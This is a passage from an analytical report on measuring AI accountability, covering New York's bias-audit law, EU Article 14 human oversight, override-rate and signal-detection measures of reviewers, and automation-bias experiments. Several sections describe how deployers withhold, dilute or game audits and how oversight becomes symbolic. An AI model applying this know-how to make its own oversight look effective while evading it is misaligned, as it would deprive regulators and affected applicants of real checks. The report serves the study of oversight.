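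Zeitlin and Vanhercke had unusually good access, including interviews with 26 insiders and nearly all of the two committees' papers up to October 2013. Their evidence weakens the claim that peer review in the EU was bound to decay. But it concerns what happened in Brussels, and more intensive review or more social recommendations may not have changed policy in the member states. The Semester is also not a test of what peer review achieves without penalties, because part of the process carries the threat of them.

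### When policy has many causes

Governments change employment policy for many reasons, which makes the evidence hard to interpret for researchers on both sides. A simple reading of Copeland and ter Haar's figures can therefore mislead. More than a third of the British measures they counted came under one guideline on skills, and most of these dated from 2009, which suggests a response to the recession. Germany appeared inactive partly because it had reformed its employment services just before the study began. Borrás and Radaelli report research on Italy and Poland showing that a change of government could also start or stop a reform.

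Governments help write the guidelines and can put their existing policies into them, so a resemblance between a guideline and a national policy does not show which came first. Governments' own accounts are not much help either, because, as Zeitlin points out, a minister may exaggerate the EU's influence to avoid blame for an unpopular reform or play it down to take credit for a popular one. PPMI and OSE encountered both strong claims of impact and outright denials, and they accepted a claim only if they could find a link between the people at the meeting and the people in charge of the reform.

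This kind of investigation can make a single case convincing, but it can't establish how much difference the Open Method of Coordination made on average. Every member state took part, so the EU had no comparison group to show what would have happened without it. The evidence on procedure is much firmer, because insiders described how governments negotiated their recommendations and how meetings ended without follow-up. That evidence supports the conclusion that reviewers had little reason to look for faults and few ways to get them corrected, but it doesn't show that national employment policies would have been just as good without the reviews.

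An AI regulator could learn more about its own scheme because it would deal with thousands of deployers instead of a few dozen governments. It could bring them into peer review in random order and compare those already taking part with those still waiting. The comparison would need a measure of oversight that did not come from the deployers' own reports.

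## The record of reporting on AI use

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Its Local Law 144 covers employers that use software to help decide whom to hire or promote. Employers arrange the audits and publish the results themselves, so the law offers some early evidence of how organisations report on their own use of AI.

An employer may publish nothing (non-filing), publish an uninformative report (vague filing), or manipulate its figures (gaming). A regulator has to respond to non-filing by finding the employers responsible, to vague filing by asking them better questions, and to gaming by repeating the measurement to catch it. A missing report is not evidence of gaming, because the employer has published no figures that it could have manipulated.

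### The audit and the impact ratio

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, an employer that uses an AI hiring tool must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and notify candidates that it uses the tool. *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) requires this notice at least ten business days before the employer uses the tool. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

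The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool favours different groups. Suppose a tool screens 400 men and 300 women, and passes 200 of the men and 135 of the women on to an interview. The selection rates are 50% and 45%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. American regulators have long used 0.8 as a rule of thumb. A lower ratio suggests discrimination but does not prove it, so it warrants a closer look. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might well be breaking others.

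The employer hires and pays the auditor, who must have no other financial stake in the employer or in the result. The software vendor has no duties under the law, even though it usually holds the data and the model an auditor would want to examine.

These audits measure only bias, but an employer's account of its human oversight can determine whether it needs an audit at all. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer that says its recruiters give the score less weight than an interview is therefore outside the law, and it does not have to prove this. So two employers can use the same product on the same kind of applicant, and only one may need an audit.

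### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, spending up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined applicant might. Wright and colleagues (2024), who organised the search, reported in *Null Compliance* that it found 18 audits and 13 notices, including 14 audits and 12 notices among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City.

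Wright and colleagues explain why their findings don't show that some 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer with nothing on its website might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the law. It might never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might have sent its notices by email, or put the audit on a page that the students missed. It might also have received a bad result and kept it private. Only some of these are violations, and outsiders can't tell which explanation applies. Researchers can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that don't, a problem the paper calls "null compliance".

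When the researchers wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Two supplied audits that the searches had missed. Another employer had posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered. One company that used such tools elsewhere said it chose not to use them for New York jobs, which suggests that the law changed at least some conduct. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because human recruiters can also be biased and the law does not require anyone to audit them.

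There is some direct evidence that employers withheld bad results. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for a companion study, *Auditing Work*, and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Wright and colleagues report that people in the audit industry said many, if not most, tools on the market have impact ratios below 0.8. Yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that the Cornell team collected were below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with low ratios in two demographic areas before the search began, and did not reply to the researchers' questions about it.

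Withholding a bad audit result may be cheaper than publishing it. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio below 0.8 would help the plaintiff. In the carbon reporting data, heavy polluters published relatively more of the information that mattered, perhaps because they expected scrutiny. An employer that withholds its audit has less reason to expect it, because outsiders can't distinguish that employer from one that doesn't use a tool.

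Wright and colleagues propose applying the law to any system that gives applicants a simplified score or rank, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. This would remove most of the employer's discretion. The EU AI Act's registration duty also covers providers who consider their systems exempt. A similar duty in New York would at least let a regulator see who has claimed an exemption, but it would have to apply to deployers.

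### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The collection has 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool for one type of job. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public collection, and some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. The researchers found 25 reports from 2023 but 2024 successors for only 13 of them, although an employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit every year.

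In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the Cornell team's nine out of 386, because an audit contains many ratios and counts towards the 53% if just one is low. Many employers and suppliers therefore did publish unfavourable figures, so withholding cannot have been universal.

The bigger problem was missing data. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditor had left those people out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. Suppose that x applicants did not state their sex and that all of them were women. If A women are known to have applied and the tool selected S of them, the true selection rate for women lies between

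S/(A + x) and (S + x)/(A + x).

In the example above, A is 300 and S is 135. With 100 applicants of unknown sex, the rate for women could be from 34% to 59%. Dividing by the men's 50% gives an impact ratio between 0.68 and 1.18, so a tool with a reported ratio of 0.9 could favour either men or women.

On this assumption, 70% of the ratios the team could test might really have been below 0.8. The researchers concede that the missing applicants probably did not all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the rest, the share fell to 28%, which still makes the published ratios a poor guarantee of fairness.

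City rules also let auditors omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Auditors often omitted Native American and Pacific Islander applicants for this reason, so applicants from the smallest groups learn least from the audits.

Some audits used no real applicants. The rules allow invented "test data" when an employer has too little data of its own, and 16% of the reports relied on it. One auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, and another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. Neither audit measured how the tool treats real people. Audits of real applicants may draw on other employers' applicants, because companies that use the same tool can pool their data. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports posted by different employers, and readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer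 named on the report.

For tools that give a score, the required statistic is the share of each group scoring above the median, which may have little to do with how an employer uses the tool. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and they are 15 men and five women, the impact ratio for interviews is one third.

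Many reports also lacked basic facts. In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it. They also could not find the job concerned in 62% of the audits, though the law does not require that. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which should be impossible when auditors divide each group's rate by the rate of the most selected group. This generally happened because auditors disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison.

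Companies still advertised the results of these audits. One supplier wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were not "influenced by any biases", though the public version of the audit apparently did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor awarded passes even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had awarded a fail.

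Much of this was lawful, since employers could follow the rules and still produce a document that was useless for judging a tool. Bromley and Powell described this gap between practice and result. The documents were also of little use to applicants, the law's intended readers. The Cornell team judged that none of the 13 distinct reports it read explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

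Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send their audits to the regulator in a standard, machine-readable format, and that the regulator publish them in one place, with old versions still available. These measures would make vague filings easier to spot and discourage employers from silently replacing a result, but they would do little about employers that decide they have nothing to file.

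### One problem or seventeen

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same documents, according to DLA Piper.

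Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. Nobody has fully investigated these violations. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts bias audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied, so they have an interest in the matter.

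The choice of companies matters as much as the difference between one and 17. All 32 came from lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, and all had already published an audit. With a closer review, the department could have found vague filings among them, but it could not have found an employer that had published nothing.

The department found one fault in its review of 32 reports. The Comptroller's staff found that it had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, and its officials cited a shortage of resources. These are more ordinary explanations than ritualism, although the result looks like ritualism from outside. Reviewers who lack the expertise to recognise a weak audit will pass it even if they are trying to find faults.

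The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, and it received only two in those two years. On its web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, it invites people to report employers that use a tool without the required audit. Applicants can do that only if they know the employer used a tool, and the notice is meant to tell them. An employer that skips both the audit and the notice is therefore much less likely to draw a complaint.

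Complaining was also difficult. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, 75% of the calls never reached the department. According to Timko and Schmidt, one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had received only two complaints, which is hardly evidence of compliance when complaints were so hard to make.

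Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller's staff, however, concluded that the law allowed proactive enforcement and that the department rarely attempted it.

The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, consult technical experts, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it refused to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about.

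The department may now have the resources to investigate. *Don't Try This in New York City*, by the law firm WilmerHale (2026), describes a more aggressive department under Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Levine became commissioner around the start of 2026. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff, and it has a new Research and Analytics Division. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, published in October 2026, reports that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. Extra analysts would weaken the argument from scarce resources, but they would still have to find out how recruiters at each company use a score before they could call a missing audit a violation.

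### Lists of the AI that public agencies use

New York City also asks its agencies to list their algorithmic tools each year. These lists have been incomplete, even though public agencies have less obvious reason than private employers to fear publishing them.

In 2023 the New York State Comptroller examined a sample of New York City agencies, including the police and the education department, and criticised "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing AI. A follow-up found that by April 2026 the city had only partly carried out the audit's recommendations. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city still had no complete inventory and no consistent standards across agencies. The city relied on agencies to declare their own tools, and some of its risk assessments were voluntary.

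City officials replied that their March 2026 list contained a record number of tools. Agencies may have become more candid, or they may have been using more AI, and nobody can tell which without an independent count of the systems in at least a few agencies.

Officials may leave AI systems off a list without meaning to conceal them. The city has only recently developed definitions of AI, and without a shared one, an official may not recognize an old scoring system as AI. Users of the Polish points table for unemployed people, for instance, might never have thought of it as AI. Clearer definitions would help prevent unintentional omissions, but finding deliberate ones would require someone to check purchasing records or visit the agency.

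The law required the city to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to analyse the agencies' tools, assess their risks and take public complaints. As of August, according to City & State, City Hall had budgeted for six positions but had announced nothing further about the office's work. If its staff start from the agencies' lists, they will assess only the tools that agencies have chosen to declare.

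An audit by Comptroller DiNapoli's staff found similar weaknesses at the state level. Government Technology reports that the audit found too little central guidance and oversight of state agencies' use of AI for tasks such as monitoring prisoners' phone calls and catching fraudulent driver's licence applications.

### Why nobody has proved manipulation

The evidence is strongest for vague filing, because anyone can read the published audits and see what they lack. The city's incomplete inventory and the auditors' accounts of withheld reports show that non-filing happens, but its extent among employers is unknown. Neither the Cornell team nor Gerchick and colleagues proved that an employer had falsified a figure. The random scores come closest to such proof, but the rules permit test data, and the researchers were working from what the auditor had published.

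This is weak evidence of honesty. Jacob and Levitt could detect cheating in Chicago because they had every pupil's answers and could retest whole classes. In New York, Wright and colleagues had only summary tables, often incomplete, and say they could not determine whether anyone had mismeasured the ratios.

Employers have also had little need to falsify anything. An employer that expects a bad ratio can decide that the law does not apply, keep the audit private or pool its data with other companies'. This law does not penalize employers for publishing a bad ratio, so the temptation to fake a good one comes mainly from fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. Gerchick et al. mention a subtler risk, "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors choose whichever data or model gives the most flattering result, possibly without reporting any false numbers.

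Setting a minimum acceptable ratio, as Wright and colleagues suggest, could change these incentives. If the city also stopped employers from opting out, those whose tools fell below the minimum would have to replace them, stop using them or manipulate the figures. With a minimum of 0.8, ratios might then bunch just above the line, the same pattern that exposed manipulation by New York's exam graders. To recognise that pattern, the city would need a complete set of ratios from before the change, but it does not currently collect the audits.

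## Measures of human oversight

There is still no agreed figure for human oversight comparable to New York's impact ratio, which is itself flawed. A regulator who wants one could ask deployers for anything from a ticked box to the results of a test of how well staff catch an AI system's mistakes.

### What Article 14 asks

The EU AI Act sets out its requirements for human oversight in Article 14, which Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) reprint in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* Oversight of a high-risk system must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

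- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output, a tendency called automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm each match before the deployer acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

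Article 14 does not say what share of a system's errors an overseer should catch. On automation bias, it only requires providers to enable people to be aware of the bias, as Laux and Ruschemeier explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. Someone can be aware of it and still give in to it. Standards bodies are working on more concrete requirements. Langer and colleagues warn that without them, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if auditors let an organisation justify its choices afterwards.

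### Named overseers, training and stop buttons

The easiest way to check compliance with Article 14 is to turn it into a list of yes/no items. Langer and colleagues give examples such as whether the overseer has received adequate training, whether the overseer has been made aware of the tendency to trust AI too much, and whether there is a stop button.

Such items have some value. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight does not arise by accident, so an organisation has to assign it to particular people and train them. An office that can't name its overseer probably has no oversight, though being able to name one doesn't guarantee it.

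*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) helps to explain why. It argues that overseers are effective only if they have the power to change what happens, enough knowledge to see a risk and know what to do about it, enough self-control to follow through, and the intention to reduce the risk. A stop button appears to provide the power, but the paper warns of "pseudo-options", such as a button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's decisions by default. A training certificate is some evidence of knowledge, though it may show only that the caseworker sat through a presentation. Self-control may fail because the work is so dull that anyone's mind would wander, and no item on the list above would reveal that.

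Langer and colleagues contrast checklists with empirical tests, in which overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice its errors and correct them properly. These tests measure what the law is meant to achieve, but they require people who know how to run such studies, and the results from one workplace may not apply to another. It is unclear how often an organisation should repeat them, for example whether to do so after each software update or change of staff.

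Langer and colleagues suggest, as one compromise, using a test when a checklist gives an unclear result. This would save money but miss symbolic compliance, because an organisation that has adopted all the right forms will produce a clear checklist result. Testing a random selection of organisations would avoid this problem.

### Counting reviews and seconds

A regulator could instead ask how much reviewing people do, measured by the share of cases they review or the time they spend on each. These two measures can give very different results, as they did at the American health insurer Cigna.

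Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica's *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) describes a Cigna system called PxDx. An algorithm flagged claims for tests or procedures that Cigna did not consider acceptable for the diagnosis, and company doctors then signed off on the denials in batches. According to the documents behind the story, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The algorithm seems to have been a simple matching rule, but the doctors were in the same position as people who review the output of more advanced AI.

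If Cigna had reported the share of these denials that a doctor had approved, the figure would presumably have been 100%. The average time spent on each denial, 1.2 seconds, is much more informative, since nobody can read a medical file that quickly.

Cigna has called the resulting lawsuit baseless and said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx, according to Hilton, in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. Patients had filed the suit in a federal court in California in July 2023. The judge let it proceed in March 2025, but found that none of the six plaintiffs had properly alleged a wrongful denial of benefits and allowed them to amend their complaint, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). By late August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained, and no court had decided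 whether the doctors' reviews were lawful. The two sides were still taking testimony, in coordination with a similar case in Connecticut. Their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class of patients. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027.

Review time is most useful for exposing reviews that can't have happened. A long review time is little proof of a real review, as the earlier example of the locked "approve" button shows. An average can also hide very short reviews. If a caseworker spends two seconds on each of 90 files and five minutes on each of the other ten, the average is 32 seconds, which might look acceptable for simple cases. A regulator would learn more from the share of files that staff approved in less time than it takes to open and read one.

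### What the override rate leaves out

The override rate seems closer to the purpose of oversight, because it counts occasions when a person disagreed with the AI. To see what it measures, let p be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong. Let h be the reviewer's hit rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and f the false alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. Then

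override rate = p·h + (1 − p)·f.

Suppose the AI is wrong in 5% of cases. A careful reviewer rejects 80% of the wrong outputs and 1.05% of the correct ones, so the override rate is 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.0105, or about 5%. Another reviewer ignores the files and rejects one output in 20 at random. On average, this reviewer rejects 5% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the correct ones, so the override rate is also about 5%.

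The table shows what happens to 1,000 cases if rejecting a wrong output always corrects it and rejecting a correct output always makes it wrong.

| | No reviewer | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 50) | 0 | 40 | 2.5 |
| Correct outputs rejected (of 950) | 0 | 10 | 47.5 |
| Override rate | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 50 | 20 | 95 |

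The random reviewer nearly doubles the number of wrong decisions, and a regulator who saw only the override rates could not tell the two reviewers apart.

Knowing the AI's error rate would not solve this, since the formula would still contain two unknowns. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and staff override 5% of its outputs, they may have caught every error, or they may have missed every error and rejected the same number of correct outputs. The hit rate can be anything from zero to 100%, so a regulator cannot conclude from matching rates that staff are catching errors.

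The override rate can also stay steady while the system gets worse. Suppose the AI's error rate doubles to 10% and the careful reviewer now catches only 40% of the errors, perhaps because the new ones are subtler. The override rate falls only from 5% to 4.9%, while missed errors rise from 10 to 60 per 1,000 cases.

The same algebra shows that a good system is hard to improve on. Review reduces the total number of wrong decisions only if p·h is greater than (1 − p)·f, or equivalently if h/f exceeds (1 − p)/p. When the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong output as a correct one. When it is wrong in 1%, the ratio must exceed 99. These thresholds treat all mistakes as equally bad, but an agency might accept several needless corrections to prevent one person from wrongly losing benefits. Even so, reviewers have to become more discriminating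 as AI improves, or they will do more harm than good.

### Sensitivity and response bias

The hit rate and false alarm rate together measure human oversight much better than the override rate does. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes interpreting the two rates with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. Here the signal is an error by the AI.

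The theory assumes that each output looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some correct outputs look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer rejects an output if it seems more suspicious than some threshold. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, and response bias is how readily the reviewer reports an error given the same evidence.

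In the standard version, the impressions in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, and sensitivity is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(h) − z(f).

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, where 50% becomes 0, higher percentages become positive and lower ones negative. For the careful reviewer, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(1.05%) is −2.31, so d′ is about 3.15. For the random reviewer, the two terms are equal, so d′ is 0.

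This separates a change in threshold from a change in sensitivity, which managers could easily confuse. Suppose headquarters tells the careful reviewer to be stricter, and the reviewer lowers the threshold until the hit rate reaches 95%. The false alarm rate then rises to about 6.6% and the override rate to 11%. Per 1,000 cases, the reviewer misses 2.5 errors instead of ten, but rejects 63 correct outputs instead of ten. Sensitivity is still 3.15, because the reviewer has become more suspicious but no better at recognising wrong outputs. Better information or more time per file might raise sensitivity.

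The best threshold for accepting AI advice depends on how accurate the AI is. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) modeled how people take AI advice and found that a general tendency to accept it improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person but can worsen them when the AI is less accurate. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that software design can also shift the threshold, even when the usual measures, accuracy and agreement with the AI, show no difference between designs.

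Langer, Baum and Schlicker apply the theory to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. Judging whether an output is unfair requires someone to choose a standard of fairness, and reasonable people disagree about which to use. It can also require looking at more than one case, since a caseworker who sees a single refusal can't tell whether the system refuses women more often than men.

In practice, h and f are hard to measure because they depend on knowing which outputs were wrong. An office's logs show which recommendations staff rejected but not which ones they should have rejected. Someone has to establish the right answer independently for a sample of cases, or plant known errors among real cases. An office can game both methods, for instance by choosing errors that are easy to spot.

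### How well reviewers catch errors

In experiments, researchers know the right answers, so they can directly measure how well people detect errors. Several recent experiments found that trained professionals let many errors through.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, had 30 practising doctors and 18 final-year medical students classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but set its accuracy at 90% for the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally zero. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue to the malfunction. Half the participants saw the AI's advice before they answered. The others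 answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the advice, which the researchers expected to protect them from the AI's mistakes.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the hit rate was also 58%, and participants followed about four in ten of the wrong recommendations. They would have done better without the system, since the unassisted answers of those who answered before seeing the advice did not get significantly worse. Answering first did not help, however, as that group's final answers in the last block were 52% correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first.

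The first block has the opposite problem. The AI alone was right 90% of the time, but participants using it were right only 81% of the time. They must have rejected at least 9% of its correct recommendations, however they handled the wrong ones. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that oversight could count as successful if people with AI outperform the AI alone, or if they do no worse than people without it. Participants did not meet the first standard when the system worked well, or the second when it worked badly.

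Only six participants said unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly about changes. Given their accuracy, their override rate can't have been higher than 29% in the first block, and it was 58% in the last. A hospital manager who pooled the figures could have detected the fault from this rise. Schlicker and colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy doctors to detect malfunctions with monitoring tools. The override rate may therefore be more useful for detecting problems with the AI than for scoring its reviewers. A real system would seldom fail so completely, though, and a milder decline would be harder to see.

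The study is a limited guide to hospitals. Participants judged one kind of sound in isolation, without seeing the patient. The system also always deteriorated in the same order, which could have affected the results.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial by Qazi and colleagues, found that erroneous AI advice worsened doctors' diagnostic reasoning even though they had been trained to evaluate such advice. The 44 doctors, all working in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. One group's advice was free of errors, while the other group's contained errors that the researchers had inserted for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the advice, according to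 NEJM Clinician. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The effect was probably larger in the three cases with erroneous advice, because the second group's score also includes the three cases without errors.

The trial had no group without AI, so some of the difference may be due to good advice helping the first group. It also had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat. But a certificate from such a course would not show that a doctor can catch the AI's mistakes. The model is now old, but this matters little because the researchers wrote the errors. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the algebra above suggests that this makes a reviewer's job harder.

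In both of these experiments the doctors may simply have found the cases difficult. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, removed most of the difficulty to isolate the effect of an AI label. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with five answers, each marked as correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved 8, and others saw work with one correct answer, which deserved 2. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed grade to a colleague or to an AI system and asked the teachers what grade they would give.

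When a colleague's proposed grade was too harsh, the teachers' own grades were on average 1.4 points away from the fair one. Labeling the proposed grade as AI-generated increased this distance by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the proposed grade was too generous, the label made no significant difference. The extra deference to harsh AI grades was clearest among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, although the differences between groups were uncertain.

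An extra 0.3 points on a ten-point scale is a small effect. The larger problem was that teachers often failed to correct an obvious mistake, no matter who had supposedly made it. The difference between harsh and generous grades still matters for measurement, because a single overall hit rate could hide it. An employment office, for example, might catch most recommendations that give people too much help but miss many that wrongly refuse it, so it should report the two hit rates separately.

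Reviewers sometimes defer too little to AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. They also made less effort when the AI seemed confident. A warning not to trust AI might therefore reduce automation bias in one office but lead reviewers in another to reject even more correct outputs. A manager would need both h and f to know which warning to give.

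These are short experiments with artificial cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, concludes that the evidence justifies monitoring but does not establish how common or how large such harm is in routine practice. Real workplaces may do better than the experiments if staff have learned a system's weaknesses, or worse if staff are under pressure from waiting patients, which the participants were not. The experiments give good reason to doubt that putting a qualified person in charge is enough, but they can't show how often reviewers in a particular office would catch errors.

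### Accountability and legitimacy

Defenders of human oversight can reply that catching errors, which is all a hit rate measures, is only part of oversight's purpose. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, cites work by Crootof, Kaminski and Price that identifies eight roles for a human in the loop, only one of which is improving accuracy. Sterz and colleagues, who focus on reducing risk, accept that oversight could also serve human autonomy, accountability or legal liability. Someone who has lost a benefit may want a person to explain the decision and answer for it, even if that person is no better than the AI at spotting mistakes. People may also find it degrading to have a machine decide their case alone.

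Detection is still necessary despite its limits as a measure, which the reply correctly points out. Article 14 requires oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks. Accountability also depends partly on what the reviewer can notice. According to Sterz and colleagues, people are morally responsible for an outcome if they have the power to change it, enough knowledge of the situation and control over their own actions. A caseworker who can't tell a wrong recommendation from a correct one lacks the relevant knowledge, so it would be unfair to blame the caseworker for the result. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), likewise says that organisations should not add a human to a process to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

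Legitimacy is a more awkward measure because oversight that doesn't work can still reassure the public. In a survey, clients might report more trust in an employment office after it announces that a person approves every decision, even if that person approves them all without reading them. A regulator who treated this trust as a success would reward symbolic compliance.

To measure accountability separately, an office could report how many people received reasons specific to their case and how many appeals reached an official with the power to reverse the decision. But a small number of appeals would prove as little as New York's two complaints. Former Cigna employees told Rucker and colleagues that the company knew many patients would pay a bill rather than take the trouble to appeal.

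## Measures of AI dependence

Caseworkers could catch every mistake an AI system makes and still be unable to do the system's work themselves. A regulator therefore needs measures other than the hit rate to judge whether an office could carry on without AI or change how AI does the work.

### Use, dependence and control

An office that uses AI for most of its work can depend on it less than an office that uses it for a single step. An employment office might use AI for 95% of its recommendations while its caseworkers take turns classifying the other 5% by hand. If the system failed, they would fall behind, but they would know what to do. Another office might use AI only to match claims against foreign pension records that nobody on the staff can read, so the staff couldn't take over if the system failed.

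Dependence does not always mean a loss of control. A payroll department can't work without computers, yet managers still decide what people earn. Someone can also formally hold great power and control very little. The online post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of an AI that hands over a remote control to the universe without explaining the buttons. The post objects that many proposed metrics don't distinguish empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. For example, if everyone lets AI write their code, they may simply be getting more done. The post suggests supplementing adoption figures with interviews, and asking whether people can predict what a system will do.

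Interviews can also reveal changes that usage figures miss. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's researchers interviewed people at 58 businesses that use the company's Claude models. They heard of few layoffs but reduced hiring, and found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. If two businesses have the same usage figures, one that has only sped up its existing jobs can return to its old way of working, while one that has redesigned them may not be able to.

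### What share of decisions AI makes

The obvious measure of delegation is the share of decisions that AI mainly makes, but the result depends heavily on how "mainly" is defined. In one quarter, staff at the office described at the start changed 120 of the system's 4,000 recommendations. The office could accurately report that AI made none of the decisions, because a person approved every case, or that it made 97% of them, because that is how often the outcome matched the system's recommendation.

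An agency that wants to look less dependent on AI can relabel its automated decisions as "assisted" and have an employee click to approve them. A stricter definition might count a decision as human only if the caseworker recorded a view before seeing the system's recommendation. Caseworkers could still enter a quick guess, but the agency would have a record of how often they and the system disagreed.

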